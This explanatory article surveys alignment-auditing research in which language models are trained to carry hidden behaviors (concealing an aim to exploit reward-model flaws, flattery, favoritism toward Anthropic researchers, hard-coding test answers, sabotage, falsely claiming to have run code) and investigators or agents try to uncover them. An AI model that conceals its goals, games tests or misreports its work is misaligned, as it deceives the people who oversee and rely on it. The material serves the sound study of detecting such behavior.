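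It is also reasonable to start with a high prior for benign explanations such as confusion, because many worrying cases have turned out to have harmless causes. But those findings come from earlier investigations, and if their methods tend to miss misalignment, the record will look more reassuring than it should. To measure that tendency, researchers need cases in which they already know the answer.

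## Blind audits: finding a planted behavior without being told the options

In a blind auditing game, one group trains a language model to behave in some odd way, and another group tries to identify the behavior without being told what to look for. Because the organizers know the right explanation, they can measure how often investigators think of it at all, which nobody could do in the motive investigations of the previous section.

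### A model that tried to please its graders

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game, described in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. They taught a version of Claude that reward models have 52 flaws, such as preferring recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong. The flaws were fictional, but the researchers trained the model to exploit them and to conceal this aim when questioned.

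The aim was more general than a set of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. During training, they rewarded the model for exploiting every flaw except five, which it had only read about. The model came to exploit those five as well.

Four teams investigated the original model. The three that received its weights and samples of its training data all discovered the hidden aim. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said such audits take a team a few days.

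The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives a better indication. Its researchers gave the same model to an investigator agent, a language model that could chat with the target, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. The data search and interpretability tools were key to the agent's success. Both can show an investigator something she wouldn't have thought to ask about in a chat.

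Another technique makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Marks's team had trained the model to hide its aim when writing as the assistant but not as the user, and the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed that aim. According to the replication, this happened in 1.2% of samples, so an investigator would need about 250 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" revealed the aim in 11.4% of samples, so about 25 would be enough. Neither technique worked on the replicated model once it had learned to conceal its aim.

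### Having the idea and checking it

In one of Anthropic's examples, the investigator agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often. It then easily confirmed this by testing the model. But an investigator who stopped there would not have found the aim behind this habit.

A single agent found the aim in only 13% of runs, partly because agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A different agent, which knew what behavior to look for, built tests that correctly distinguished models with the behavior from models without it in 88% of runs. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that thinking of the right hypothesis was harder than testing it.

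A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model without knowing what to look for. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

Comparing auditing tools takes more than one hidden aim, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors for *AuditBench*, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained four models for each behavior, 56 in total. Half learned the behavior from documents describing it and half from example conversations. They also trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

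The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behavior. Each combination of tool and target had 16 runs.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
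| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target continues many answers that begin with words chosen for it | 51.6% |
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | The investigator writes each prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | Provides summaries of conversations that a separate auditing program held with the target | 30.9% |
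| Honesty steering | Shifts the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the tool runs them all and returns the results. The techniques themselves were no better than chat, so the gain came from trying many different prompts.

Success rates differed widely between targets. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the planted behavior from documents. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

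A low score may also reflect the version of the tool that was tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a new honesty-steering tool found 83% to 91% of the behaviors, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. These figures cover only the models that had learned from documents, which are the easier ones to audit.

### Praise for Anthropic's researchers

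One planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and ordinary feedback to everyone else. An agent that only chatted with this model rarely discovered the behavior, because the model seemed normal unless the user mentioned working at Anthropic. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent find it.

With scaffolded user sampling, the agent had the model write messages as if it were the user. In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues quote one of these messages: "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The model had learned from material about such users, so it produced them when inventing a user. This gave the agent its hypothesis, which it tested by comparing how the model treated users from different AI companies, and it found the favoritism.

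The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model that had learned from documents and in 14 of 16 on the one that had learned from conversations. Both models had the weaker training against confessing. The agent got Anthropic researchers for its list of hypotheses from the model's own text, so it didn't have to think of them itself.

### Clues that the agent didn't use

Other tools produced good clues that did not lead to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed activity in a directly relevant entry, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this plainly,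 but agents mistook it for flattery.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They say it is easy to check a hypothesis against evidence but hard to generate the right one from a large space of possibilities. Hindsight may explain some of the gap. One of their measures of a tool's usefulness relied on a judge that already knew the planted behavior, and knowing it makes clues easier to recognize.

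Agents also underused their tools, never trying unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. But they could also rely on a tool too much. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model chances to commit serious sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the others almost never raised. In effect, they had adopted the list of hypotheses behind Petri's scenarios, which did not match the planted behaviors well.

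### The benchmark is a list too

Success in these audits may not carry over to a behavior that nobody has imagined. People invented the 14 behaviors, and each can be described in one sentence. Several are familiar worries about AI, so a language model is likely to propose them. The agents also started with the information that somebody had planted a behavior.

An early version of the benchmark contained an example. An automated check of 11,060 transcripts from that version found that in about 20% of them, the target had continued past the end of its answer and written the user's next message. An error in the training data caused this. An agent that reported the behavior would have earned no credit, because it wasn't the planted one. The researchers noticed it only because they searched the transcripts for behaviors they hadn't planted. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models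 and repeated the experiments.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. They therefore test tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which will best resemble future systems. This guards against tools that exploit one training method, but it doesn't add behaviors the designers failed to imagine. Anthropic concedes something similar about its own planted behaviors, but its agents also found behaviors nobody had planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4.

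The success rates also help interpret an audit that finds nothing. Marks told VentureBeat that if the best auditors fail to find a hidden goal, this provides some assurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and that auditors never raise false alarms. If they would find such a behavior 58% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 4.5%. If they would find it 22% of the time, the average for the hardest group of AuditBench models, the chance falls only to 8%. If they would never think of the behavior, the chance stays at 10%.

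### Oddities that nobody planted

Several projects in 2026 searched ordinary models instead. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated methods to elicit more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behavior. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searched for types of user request that make a model violate a written description of its intended character. This search can find requests that nobody anticipated, but the written description determines what counts as a violation. In a follow-up to its earlier work on harmful actions by AI agents, Anthropic simulated scenarios that its researchers had thought up.

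In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) check for a suspected behavior by training a model on examples of it while changing only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behavior should pick it up more easily. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code it never ran, as Chowdhury and colleagues had found. Changing 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% as much of this behavior as changing all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found in this model.

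The method doesn't require knowing what triggers the behavior, but someone has to supply examples of the behavior. It therefore helps check a hypothesis, which has to come from elsewhere, in this case a large automated search.

Without planted behaviors, researchers can't count the oddities they miss, but they could roughly estimate the total by comparing two searches. Suppose one search finds 100 oddities, the other finds 80, and 40 appear in both. The second search found 40% of the first search's oddities, which suggests that its 80 are about 40% of the total, or 200 oddities in all. This assumes that the searches miss things independently. Two searches that rely on similar language models would probably miss many of the same oddities, so the true total would be higher.

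### Naming the behavior or choosing a label

Some audits are closer to multiple-choice tests. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a human auditor had to label each of five models as a saboteur or benign. The researchers had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it. With the help of an automated auditing agent, the auditor labeled all five correctly within two hours. The chance of doing this by flipping a coin for each model is 1 in 32.

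The automated agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the overall report left it out for the other two models. Supplying the right hypothesis was not enough, because the agent lost the evidence when it summarized thousands of transcripts. The auditor found many of the incriminating examples by reading transcripts with high scores for "unprompted bizarre behavior", a catch-all category that doesn't specify what kind of behavior is bizarre.

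An auditor can choose the right label in a multiple-choice audit without understanding what is wrong. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) describes a game in which a team looks for the misaligned model in a pair, with hints about the undesired behavior. A random guess is right half the time, and any visible difference between the two models might reveal the answer. In AuditBench, the auditor has to name the specific behavior and what activates it, so succeeding by luck is much less likely, even with ten guesses.

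However, a multiple-choice audit can measure false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues included two benign models, and their auditor put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each, despite some warning signs. Every AuditBench target has a planted behavior, and the instructions encourage agents to submit close to ten guesses. An agent that would report ten hidden behaviors in an ordinary model could still get a high score. To measure false alarms as well as missed behaviors, a free-answer audit would need to include some models with no planted behavior and accept "nothing found" as the right answer for them.
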